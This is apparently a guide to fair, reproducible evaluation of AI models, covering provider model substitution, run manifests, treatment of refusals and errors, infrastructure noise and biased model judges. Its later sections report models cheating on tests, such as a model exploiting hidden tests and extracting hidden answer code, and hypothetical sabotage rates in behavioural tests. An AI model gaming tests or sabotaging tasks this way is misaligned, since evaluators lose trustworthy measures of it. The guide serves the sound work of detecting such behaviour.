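| Compare exact text with randomness off | No service's outputs exactly matched those of a local copy | No |
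| Compare the probabilities given to each token | The clearest signal, although hardware and software also shift the values | No |

A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. An evaluator's check should therefore include some unpublished items.

Mei and colleagues designed a newer test that needs only the returned text and a local copy of the claimed model. For each token t in a response, the local copy gives the surprisal s, which is high when the token was improbable. It also gives the average surprisal H that the model would produce at that point, and the variance σ². The score for the response is

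z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Responses from the claimed model should score near zero, while those from another model tend to contain improbable tokens and score higher. An honest provider's temperature setting shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that best centres the batch on zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count is higher than honest providers usually produce.

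The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 ordinary services. When a tenth of 200 responses came from a substitute, the test had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and response length. The chance was lowest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, at 33 per cent for one deployment of that release on short responses and zero for another on long ones. Services with 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short responses, while one that added its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits. A flag therefore shows that something about the service is unusual, but not necessarily the weights. Mei and colleagues, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, mixed in the substituted responses themselves, so the test has not been tried on a provider that is trying to evade it.

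The effect of a missed substitution depends on the claim. If a tenth of the answers come from a model that scores 20 points lower, the overall score falls by 2 points, which a 100-item test could hardly detect. Behavioural findings are easier to distort. If model A never commits sabotage and its substitute does so in 30 per cent of scenarios, the same one-in-ten mixture produces a sabotage rate of 3 per cent, and the evaluator would wrongly report that model A sometimes commits sabotage.

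### Changes over time

A developer can also replace a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. The provider could point that name at updated versions, so the evaluators could not assume they had tested the same model twice.

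The evaluator should first request a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, rather than a general name that points to the latest release. If requests go through an aggregator, the evaluator should also use a single provider throughout. The harness should save the model identifier returned with every response, since this can reveal a redirected name or a fallback, although it is only the provider's statement about what it ran.

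Repeating the same few items at the start and end of the run gives some independent evidence of whether the model changed. The evaluator should compare scores rather than exact wording, and should run the items twice at the start to see how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan calls this a null test. He cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which answers from unchanged versions differed on 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions.

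A small set of items can detect only large changes. If the evaluator runs 20 items with five trials each, and the model solves each item about half the time, the standard error of the difference between the two sessions is about 7 points. A change would then need to be at least roughly 14 points to be distinguishable from noise. That is enough to detect lost reasoning on the scale that MiniMax reported, but detecting a 5-point change would take about 800 trials per session.

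Behavioural tests are worth repeating with reasoning switched off, if the model allows it. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, of which up to three-quarters was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

The International Network recommends testing a few items before the full run to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores, and investigating any large discrepancy. If the main test is new or private, the evaluator can use a public one for this check. Agreement with published scores rules out gross faults such as missing responses, but it can't rule out quantisation, as the MMLU scores in the table show.

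All the models should run in the same period, preferably in alternating batches, so that temporary problems at a provider don't affect only one model's results. If a run is delayed, a model may also become unavailable. A week after Fable 5's launch, Artificial Analysis listed it as unavailable.

### What remains unverifiable for closed models

For an open model, the evaluator can settle most doubts by downloading the weights and running them, although a self-hosted model can also have a faulty chat template or inference engine. For a closed model, the evaluator can't run any test that needs a local copy. Published scores are also less helpful, because they often come from the company that serves the model. If a cloud company also sells the model, the evaluator can compare outputs from that service and the developer's API, but a match would show only that the two services behave alike.

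An outsider can therefore find evidence that a closed model has changed, but cannot confirm which weights produced an answer. Cai and colleagues see the most promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with a small open model, this reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to adopt the technology, and somebody has to publish a fingerprint of the genuine weights to check against. Without both, the evaluator of the intrusion test can attribute the scores only to the service that returned a given identifier between two stated dates, and has to take the developer's word for which weights produced them.

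## The run manifest: what to record and how

A *manifest* is a machine-readable file that records the details of one run, which mostly don't fit in a results table, so that a reader can interpret the score, check it against the logs and run the test again. For example, model A might score 75 per cent on the intrusion test, and a colleague who repeats the test six months later might get 61. To find the cause, she needs to know which tasks the first evaluator used, which model identifier the service returned, what the settings were, and how the grader treated trials that ran out of tokens.

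### A discrepancy that nobody could explain

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an older evaluation of three code-writing models on 421 programming problems. The models were the public Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it with further training. In the first run, all three produced invalid Python (code that Python's parser rejects) in about 0.4 per cent of answers. In the second run, the public model's rate was still 0.4 per cent, but the rates of the two versions with further training had risen to 63 and 67 per cent, mostly because of extra closing brackets.

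The first run's records gave the temperature, a second randomness setting and the limit on new tokens. All three matched the second run, so they can't explain the change. The records did not include the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the chat template, the context length or the stop tokens, which tell the software where an answer ends. Fetanat also couldn't find checksums, which would have shown whether the trained models' files were the same in both runs. A damaged file, a different template or a different tokenizer could each have produced the brackets, and the surviving records don't show which did.

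The headline score barely reflected the damage. A model judge graded the answers, and a problem counted as solved if the judge approved at least one of 32. By that measure, one of the trained models fell only from 96.7 to 93.9 per cent. Fetanat found the damage by checking whether the first run's answers parsed, which was possible because they had been kept.

Records this thin are common. Batzner and colleagues maintain Every Eval Ever, a public database that by May 2026 held more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. They find that, when each format counts equally, 23 per cent of records give the temperature and 27 per cent give the inference platform (the service that ran the model). When each result counts equally, the platform is missing or marked unknown in 98 per cent of records. The platform figure is much worse by this count probably because a few large sources dominate it. One contributor,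 alphaXiv, supplied 71 per cent of the results.

These percentages describe what evaluators published, and some evaluators may have fuller unpublished records. Research papers show similar gaps. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey of 9,018 papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36 per cent named the inference engine.

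### A manifest for one run

The manifest below describes an invented run of model A on the intrusion test. It uses YAML, a plain-text format that people and programs can read. The strings of letters and digits are shortened hashes, which identify the longer texts or files they were computed from.

```yaml
# Identity and purpose
run_id: intrusion-A-004
purpose: final run for comparison intrusion-2026-09
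replaces: intrusion-A-003 (harness fault)
time_utc: 2026-09-14 08:02 to 2026-09-16 21:47

# Items
item_set: intrusion-tasks 2.1.0, all 100 tasks
items_sha256: 4be17a...c09a

# Model and access path
model_requested: model-a-2026-08-20
model_returned: model-a-2026-08-20 (all responses)
access_path: developer API, no aggregator
weights_precision: unknown
safeguards: off, by agreement with the developer

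# Generation settings
temperature: not adjustable
reasoning_effort: high
max_output_tokens: 64000

# Harness and tools
harness: intrusion-harness 1.4.2, compaction at 150000 tokens
code_commit: 9d02f7e, no uncommitted changes
prompt_sha256: e81c05...77b2
tools: [shell, python, file_editor]

# Budget
trials_per_item: 5
token_limit_per_trial: 10000000

# Grader
grader: flag-check 1.1.0 (program)
score_rule: mean of all trials, higher is better, token limit is a failure

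# Software and hardware
environment: container 5a90d3...1f4e, 8 processor cores, 32 GB memory

# Outcomes and cost
outcomes: {passed: 375, failed: 88, token_limit: 37, refused: 0, missing: 0}
score: 0.75
usage: {tokens: 1900000000, cost_usd: 1840, prices_as_of: 2026-09-14}

# Logs
logs: {file: intrusion-A-004.eval, rows: 500, sha256: b3f6e2...8d10}
```

### The errors that the fields prevent

An evaluator may run a test dozens of times while fixing bugs and tuning prompts, and the logs of an abandoned run look much like those of the final one. The identifier and the purpose distinguish them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to tag every log with its purpose, settings and relation to other runs. Verma advises creating the manifest before the model starts, because someone who reconstructs it afterwards can miss the setting that changed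 the score. The evaluator adds the outcomes and the log hashes when the run ends.

Two runs can use item sets with the same name but different items. Batzner and colleagues ran three models on 14 tests from the HELM evaluation framework and compared their results with HELM's official ones, item by item. For the test called Entity-Matching, the two runs had no items in common, although both had followed the same HELM recipe. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the recipe selected different ones. Comparing hashes of the items reveals this kind of mismatch.

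Under model and access path, the manifest needs the exact identifiers and the provider, because the same weights can perform differently from one provider to another. Even small differences in spelling can split a model's results. The Every Eval Ever database lists 610 results under "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 under "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so a search for either spelling finds only about half of them.

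Of the generation settings, the output limit can distort scores the most. Verma gave the open model Qwen3-8B 1,319 maths problems under several limits and changed nothing else. It scored 0.08 per cent with 8 tokens per answer, 51.55 per cent with 256, and 93.18 per cent with 1,024. Most evaluators would be suspicious of a score near zero. The 256-token result is more misleading because it looks like a mediocre model's real score, although 59 per cent of the answers had hit the limit.

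The manifest includes harness fields because changing the harness can move a score by many points, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. A version number records planned changes, and a hash of the prompt also reveals edits that somebody made without changing the version.

A reader needs the number of trials and the scoring rule to tell whether 75 per cent is the share of trials that succeeded or the share of tasks that model A solved at least once in five attempts. The token limit also matters, because a run with 100 million tokens per trial would be a different test.

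The manifest should record a separate version for the grader, because grading rules affect scores. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 per cent. The definition of the metric can vary too. Batzner and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 5.47 when they averaged over tokens and 8.79 when they averaged over words in the same text. If the grader is a model judge, the manifest should also give the judge model's version, prompt and settings.

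Software and hardware matter most when the evaluator runs the weights. In the survey that Verma cites, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths test varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, with the same prompts, precision and hardware. For a hosted model, the evaluator can describe only their own software and hardware, which is still useful in agent tests because a slow machine can make the model's tools time out.

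The outcome counts show how the evaluator treated results that are neither a pass nor a failure. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) describes software for tests in which a model judge chooses the better of two answers. It includes a manifest from a real run of 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties, 2 missing results and a win rate of 0.143. If a tie is worth half a win, the model earned 4 points, and the reported rate matches 4 divided by 28, not 4 divided by 30, which is 0.133. A reader can therefore work out that the software left out the missing results instead of counting them as losses.

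Batzner and colleagues found that the Pythia model's official outputs on one HELM test were empty and had scored zero. When they ran the model themselves, it gave answers and scored low, but above zero. A count of empty outputs in the official record would have shown readers that the zeros did not measure Pythia's reasoning.

Cost belongs in the manifest because nobody can recover it reliably later. When Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of repeating the runs in their database, they had to assume the length of the tests, the prices and the use of judges, and their estimates ranged from about $4,000 to $368,000. Recording tokens as well as dollars lets a reader recalculate the cost when prices change.

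Finally, the manifest links to the full logs, which have a row for every trial. The International Network recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the environment, and separate logs of any model judge. A later comparison needs more than a total. Fetanat no longer had the judge's verdicts on each problem from the first run, so could not match them with those from the second, and had to treat the two runs as independent when calculating confidence intervals for the change.

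### Recording values that others can check

The command that started a run is an incomplete record because it omits every setting the evaluator didn't type. If the next version of the harness changes the default temperature, the same command will produce a different run. Lushtaku and colleagues therefore save both the exact command and the resolved values, which are the settings in force after the software fills in its defaults. If a hosted service applies its own default without revealing it, the evaluator can record that the setting was left to the provider and that the value is unknown.

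Filling such gaps with the usual value makes a guess look like a fact. The Every Eval Ever format leaves an unknown setting out and records its absence, but its converters don't always follow this principle. When the converter for lm-eval-harness, a popular framework, finds no numeric score for an item, it enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. A reader then has to go back to the original data to tell a missing score from a wrong answer. A manifest should use separate words for a value that is unknown, a setting that doesn't exist for this model, and a value the evaluator is withholding.

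A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. To fingerprint a list of items, the evaluator can hash each item, sort the results and hash the sorted list. Two runs with the same items in a different order will then have the same fingerprint.

The hash has to cover the content of the items. JudgeArena hashes their index numbers, which confirms only that two runs drew the same numbers. If the data set is reordered between runs, number 17 may refer to a different question while the hash stays the same, so this check could miss the kind of fault that affected Entity-Matching. Every Eval Ever hashes each question together with its reference answer, which is how Batzner and colleagues discovered that the two Entity-Matching runs had no items in common.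 A hash shows that something differs but not what, so the evaluator should also keep the full text of the prompts and items.

A commit identifier in the version-control system Git names one saved state of the code. It doesn't cover edits made after that save, so the manifest should also record whether there were any. For the evaluation itself, the International Network suggests semantic versioning, in which the three parts of a number such as 2.1.0 stand for redesigns, smaller additions and bug fixes. A label such as "main", which refers to whatever version is newest, doesn't identify the version that was used. Verma recommends an automatic check that rejects a manifest if it contains such a label, lacks a required field or the scorer's version, or has a hash that doesn't match its file.

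An evaluator who finds a mistake should never overwrite the old run. Batzner and colleagues propose adding a corrected record and linking it to the original in both directions, so that anyone who cited the old figure can find its replacement. If the grader had a bug, the outputs may still be usable, and the new manifest can point to the same logs and list a new grader version. Keeping every run also makes it harder to repeat a test until the score looks right and publish only the last attempt.

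### A second file for the whole comparison

To tell whether the four runs are comparable, the evaluator needs, as well as four good manifests, a file that lists the runs and every difference in their set-ups. Here is one for the intrusion test, again with invented values.

```yaml
comparison_id: intrusion-2026-09
main_claim: A completes a larger share of the tasks than B
runs: {A: intrusion-A-004, B: intrusion-B-002, C: intrusion-C-002, D: intrusion-D-003}

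identical: [item_set, items_sha256, safeguards, harness, code_commit,
  prompt_sha256, tools, trials_per_item, token_limit_per_trial,
  grader, score_rule, environment]

different:
  model_requested, model_returned:
    status: intended
    reason: the models are the subject of the comparison
  reasoning_effort:
    values: {A: high, B: max, C: high, D: high}
    status: intended
    reason: highest level that each model offers
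  time_utc:
    status: disclosed
    reason: batches alternated, but D finished two days late
  access_path:
    values: {A: developer API, B: developer API, C: developer API, D: cloud service}
    status: disclosed
    reason: only the cloud service offered D without safeguards
  max_output_tokens:
    values: {A: 64000, B: 64000, C: 32000, D: 64000}
    status: disclosed
    reason: limit set by the provider, reached in 4 of C's 500 trials

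equality_unconfirmed: [weights_precision, temperature]
```

A program can compare the manifests and list their differences, but a person has to give each one a status and a reason. A difference is intended if it is part of the design, and disclosed if the evaluator would have preferred to avoid it. For each disclosed difference, the file should give enough detail for readers to judge how much it matters. For example, Model C's lower output limit affected 4 of 500 trials. Even if all four would otherwise have succeeded, C's score would rise by only 0.8 points.

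The list may also contain a difference that nobody planned. For example, a colleague may have corrected the harness's handling of timeouts after model A had finished, so A ran on a different commit from the other three models. Before publishing the comparison, the evaluator needs to either run A again with the corrected code or disclose the difference and count how many of A's trials timed out.

Unknown values need care because a simple program will report them as identical. The precision of the weights is unknown for all four models and may well differ between them. Users can't adjust the temperature, and each developer may have fixed it at a different value. The file therefore lists these two fields separately from the identical ones.

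### Three existing formats

Few evaluators need to invent a format. The table compares three that cover much of the same ground.

| | Inspect log | Every Eval Ever | JudgeArena manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Records runs in the Inspect framework | Stores results from any source, including papers | Records comparisons scored by a model judge |
| Item-level results | Inside the log | Optional separate file, linked by checksum and row count | Separate table, listed with its size |
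| Identity of the items | Full input and target of each item | Hash of each question and its reference answer | Hash of the index numbers |
| Identity of the code | Git revision and package versions | Name and version of the framework | Git commit and dependency versions |
| Main weakness | Covers only runs made with Inspect | Most settings are optional | Has no checksum for the model's weights |

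Inspect writes its log automatically. The log starts with the status of the run, which UK AISI defines as "started", "success" or "error", so an unfinished run is easy to recognise. The task, the model, the generation settings and every item follow. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect can store the log as plain text or in its own more compact format, the default since version 0.3.46, and the same functions read both. UK AISI's *inspect log*, a reference page, lists a command that extracts a run's configuration from its log, which is a convenient starting point for repeating the run.

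Every Eval Ever divides a record into five blocks: the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, the results, and optional item-level data. The source block records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the person who submitted the record. The results block specifies whether a lower score is better.

An evaluator who works in Inspect can use its log as the main record and add information the software cannot capture, such as the purpose of the run, the agreement to switch off safeguards and the reasons for each setting. Batzner and colleagues provide a converter from Inspect's format to theirs for sharing results. The original log is still worth keeping because the converter changes some values. For example, it can replace the model name in the request, "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", with the dated version from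 the responses.

### Repeatability and secrecy

A manifest can identify the judge model that a test used, but nobody can run the test with that judge again once the model is gone. Lushtaku and colleagues' claim that their manifest is sufficient to reconstruct any evaluation fully is therefore too strong, even for JudgeArena, which can use hosted models as well as local ones. They note that GPT-4o, which several well-known tests used as a judge, is being retired.

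Running a model from local weights doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. When Verma changed only the software routine that computes attention, one of the main operations in a language model, the output text changed on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Recording the random seed doesn't prevent such changes. The International Network notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches.

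Verma therefore distinguishes a manifest from a replay bundle. The bundle adds the order and grouping of the requests, the contents of temporary memory, the state of the random-number generators and a copy of the whole software environment. It gives the best chance of reproducing a run word for word, which is useful for investigating a fault. A comparison of models seldom needs that much, because it's enough if the score from a second run under the same conditions differs from the first by no more than chance would explain.

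The public copy of the manifest should omit the intrusion tasks, because they could help an attacker and future models could train on them. It should also omit working methods of bypassing safeguards and the address of any service that offers a model without safeguards. Saved commands need checking before publication, because an evaluator may have typed a password or an access key into one.

The evaluator can keep a complete manifest in a secure place and publish a copy that replaces each sensitive value with the word "withheld". If the copy also includes a hash of each withheld value, the evaluator can later prove to an auditor who sees the original that nobody has changed the value. A plain hash can reveal a short value, because an outsider who suspects one of twenty service addresses can hash all twenty and see which one matches. The evaluator should add a long random string to the value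 before hashing it, and keep that string with the complete manifest.

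## Running and scoring every model alike

In the sample manifest, all of model A's 500 trials ended in a pass, a failure or the token limit, which is unusual. In most comparisons, some trials end without a clear pass or failure, and this happens more often with some models than with others. The evaluator has to decide how to count each kind of ending, keep the evaluation infrastructure from disadvantaging one model more than another, and check whether the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them.

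### How a trial can end

In one task of the intrusion test, the model has to break into a simulated server and return a flag, which is a secret string stored there. The trial succeeds if the model returns the right flag and fails if it returns a wrong one or gives up.

The trial may also stop before the model has answered, because the model refuses, its output is cut off at the output limit, the harness reaches its time limit, or the developer's API returns an error. The task itself may be broken. OpenAI lists missing files, unreliable services and scoring rules that require details missing from the instructions. Finally, the model may return the right flag because it found an answer file that the evaluator had left accessible.

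For most of these endings, it helps to ask whether the cause is part of the configuration the claim is about. A model that runs out of tokens has failed under the budget in the claim, whereas a provider outage means the model hasn't been tested.

| Ending | Usual treatment in a capability comparison | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Count as a failure and report the number | If the claim is about the model without safeguards, test a configuration that has them off |
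| Output cut off | Count as a failure if the limit is part of the stated budget | If the evaluator set the limit too low by mistake, raise it and rerun every model |
| Time-out | Count as a failure if the model used up the time | If the provider or the test machine stalled, rerun the trial |
| API error | Rerun, up to a fixed number of times | If the error persists, count the trial as missing |
| Broken task | Repair it and rerun every model, or drop it for every model | None |
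| Success by cheating | Count as a failure and report the number | In a behavioural test, the cheating may be the finding |

In behavioural tests, a trial that stops before the model has had the chance to commit sabotage is not evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a fifth of the trials time out and the model commits sabotage in 30 per cent of the rest. Counting the time-outs as "no sabotage" would lower the rate to 24 per cent, making the model look safer only because the server was unreliable.

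### When the treatment decides the winner

The invented counts below are for the intrusion test with the safeguards left on. Each model has 500 trials.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 330 | 345 |
| Failed | 90 | 140 |
| Refused | 60 | 10 |
| API error | 20 | 5 |
| **Score if refusals and errors are failures** | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| **Score if refusals are failures and errors are dropped** | 68.8% | 69.7% |
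| **Score if both are dropped** | 78.6% | 71.1% |

B leads by 3 points under the first treatment, and A leads by 7.5 under the last. The middle row shows that refusals account for most of the reversal. Both results are correct, but the first row describes what a user of each model would get, while the last describes how often each model succeeded when it made a full attempt.

The dropped trials may be the hardest ones, as with discarded time-outs, in which case the last row compares A on an easier set with B on nearly the whole set. If all of A's refused and interrupted trials had succeeded, it would have scored 82 per cent, so its score lies between 66 and 82 per cent, while B's lies between 69 and 72. Because these ranges overlap, the evaluator can't tell from the counts alone which model is better at the tasks.

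The evaluator should therefore choose a treatment before the run, apply it to every model, publish the counts and report the result under the other treatment too. One sentence is enough if the models rank in the same order under both treatments, but a reversal should be reported next to the headline result. OpenAI likewise asks that reports explain whether refusals were part of the results and how many samples they compromised.

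Missing tasks need the same care as missing trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini results omit 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, or 4.6 per cent, so a lead of less than 4.6 percentage points over a model tested on the full set could depend on the omitted problems.

### Successes that the model did not earn

Cheating is harder to handle than refusals because it looks like success until someone examines it. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of known length, so a few false successes on long tasks can raise the estimate a lot.

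METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon at 50 per cent reliability depended almost entirely on how METR counted such trials.

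| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the trials left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

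The three treatments measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task that Sol completes by permitted means when it is free to cheat. This may understate its ability, because when Sol takes a shortcut, the run doesn't show whether it could have completed the task without one. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which is hard to reconcile with 270 hours. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

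The first estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human review showed that some of the successes came from cheating. A rival model with a horizon of 8 hours would have ranked behind GPT-5.4 before the review and ahead of it afterwards. If the evaluator had reviewed only GPT-5.4, the change in ranking would have been unfair, because the rival's 8 hours might have included cheating too.

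Evaluators can prevent some cheating by removing the opportunity. In tests built from public software projects, an agent can find the real fix online or in the project's history. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, reran two such tests in a stricter harness. The harness restored the original history only for scoring and blocked internet access except to software package registries. On SWE-bench Multilingual, scores fell by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, by 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5 and by 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max.

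The open channels apparently helped the newer Claude model far more than the older one, so leaks explain part of the gap between them on the standard harness. Some of the drop in scores on the stricter harness may reflect lost access to legitimate information. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own test, built from private code, but the stricter harness lowered the score of Cursor's model too.

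METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator should therefore state in every task what is off limits, using the same words for every model. Otherwise, a model that acted on a permissive reading of an ambiguous rule may get the same label as one that broke a clear rule.

### Noise from the machinery

An agent on a coding test installs software and runs programs inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allocation of processor time and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how this allocation affected scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

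Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the recommended memory but killed the container as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed the limit briefly. Anthropic then ran one Claude model with one harness at six resource levels, from strict enforcement to no limit.

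When the recommended resource limits were strictly enforced, 5.8 per cent of trials ended in infrastructure errors. The figure fell to 2.1 per cent at three times the recommended resources and 0.5 per cent with no limit. Between strict enforcement and the threefold limit, the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold limit and no limit, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, as the model was now solving tasks by methods that need a lot of memory, such as loading large software packages. The total gain in success from strict limits to none was 6 points.

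The crashed trials show why dropping errors can be unsafe. Suppose a model succeeds in 300 of 500 trials and crashes in 29 others, all of which it would have failed. Dropping the crashes raises its score from 60 to 63.7 per cent, which rewards the model for using too much memory. An error is safe to drop or rerun only if its cause is unrelated to what the model did.

Giving every model the same memory doesn't remove the problem either, because the size of the limit affects which working style it favours. On a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.

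Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several Claude models but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises setting the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb brief peaks. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched. The first two models in the four-model example are exactly 3 points apart.

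Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test, adopts this approach. Terminal-Bench describes running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of 8 hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had left off a setting that allows longer outputs, and they acknowledge that it might have helped. This is a case for reporting the number of cut-off outputs separately, since readers can't otherwise tell how much Sonnet 5's score depends on that setting.

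Server load is another source of noise. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect formally. A slow API matters most when the test has a time limit.

Load can even change the text a model produces at temperature zero, when it should always choose the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A busy server groups requests differently from a quiet one, which can change the order of the additions, and different chips may also use different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens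 are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and every later token is then based on different text.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores on mathematical reasoning tests were highly sensitive to random seeds, sampling settings and prompt format, and even to hardware and software. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, whichever model is tested. When the researchers re-evaluated recent training methods in a standard set-up, many of the reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank to modest ones. The study used small models that are now old, so its figures are a poor guide to current frontier models.

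Running the models in alternating batches, or interleaving them, also keeps faults in the test machines from affecting only one model. Suppose a fault makes a tenth of Monday's trials time out, and both models would otherwise succeed 70 per cent of the time. If A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, A scores 63 per cent and B scores 70. If the evaluator alternates them over both days, each loses about 3.5 points and the gap disappears. The harness can take one item at a time and run it on every model in random order, with the same number of parallel trials for each.

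Interleaving works best for faults in equipment that the models share. An outage at A's provider still affects only A, so the evaluator should also spread the run over several days, as Anthropic suggests for public coding tests. Trials that an outage interrupted should be rerun. Repeated trials average out the remaining random variation, and the standard error accounts for the repetition.

### When a model is the grader

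Evaluators often use a model judge when a program can't do the scoring, as with the tone of a reply or a suspected act of sabotage. Epoch AI notes that the choice of judge can have a sizable impact on the score, as can the choice of model to play the customer.

A judge may favour its own outputs because it is less likely to notice mistakes it would have made itself. Models from one company share much of their training, so the preference can extend to the company's other models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of nine model judges with experts' ratings of more than 5,000 outputs. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own outputs higher scores than the quality justified, and they also favoured other models from the same family.

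An answer's style can affect a judge's choice as much as which model wrote it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which a judge chooses between a model's answers and those of a baseline. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model won 22.9 per cent of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked to be verbose. All these judges are now old, and newer ones may have weaker or different preferences, so evaluators have to measure the bias of the judge they use.

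An error that affects all models equally does less damage to a comparison than one that differs between them. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are really correct, s the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and w the share of wrong outputs that it passes. The observed score is

S = ps + (1 − p)w.

A judge passes a fraction s of a model's correct outputs and a fraction w of its wrong ones. If s and w are the same for both models, the observed gap between their scores is (s − w) times the true gap, so an imperfect judge shrinks the gap but keeps the order if s is greater than w. For example, if model A is correct 70 per cent of the time, model B is correct 66 per cent of the time, and the judge passes 95 per cent of correct outputs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, A scores 69.5 per cent and B scores 66.1 per cent. If the judge comes from B's developer and passes 25 per cent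 of B's wrong outputs, B's score rises to 71.2 per cent, which puts it ahead of A even though A is correct more often.

Hiding the models' names from the judge takes little effort and removes one source of favouritism. The evaluator should also delete phrases in which a model identifies itself, although a judge may still respond to a familiar style. The judge's version, prompt and settings must stay fixed for the whole comparison. If the judge changes halfway through, the evaluator has to grade every model's outputs again. If the judge compares answers in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

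Even with these precautions, people have to grade a sample from every model, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict, to find out whether the judge is biased. In the example, a random sample of about 200 outputs from each model should include about 60 wrong ones. The judge would pass about 6 of A's wrong outputs and 15 of B's, a difference large enough to notice. An overall agreement rate could hide the problem, because the judge would agree with people on about 93 per cent of A's outputs and 88 per cent of B's, and both figures look acceptable.

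A second judge model from another company costs less than human grading and can grade every output. If the two judges rank the models differently, the report should give both rankings, and the human graders should concentrate on the outputs the judges disagree about. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than it appears, since both may prefer long answers.

### Reading transcripts from every model

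A transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's messages, its tool calls and whatever reasoning the developer makes available. METR runs each task six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should take only about a day.

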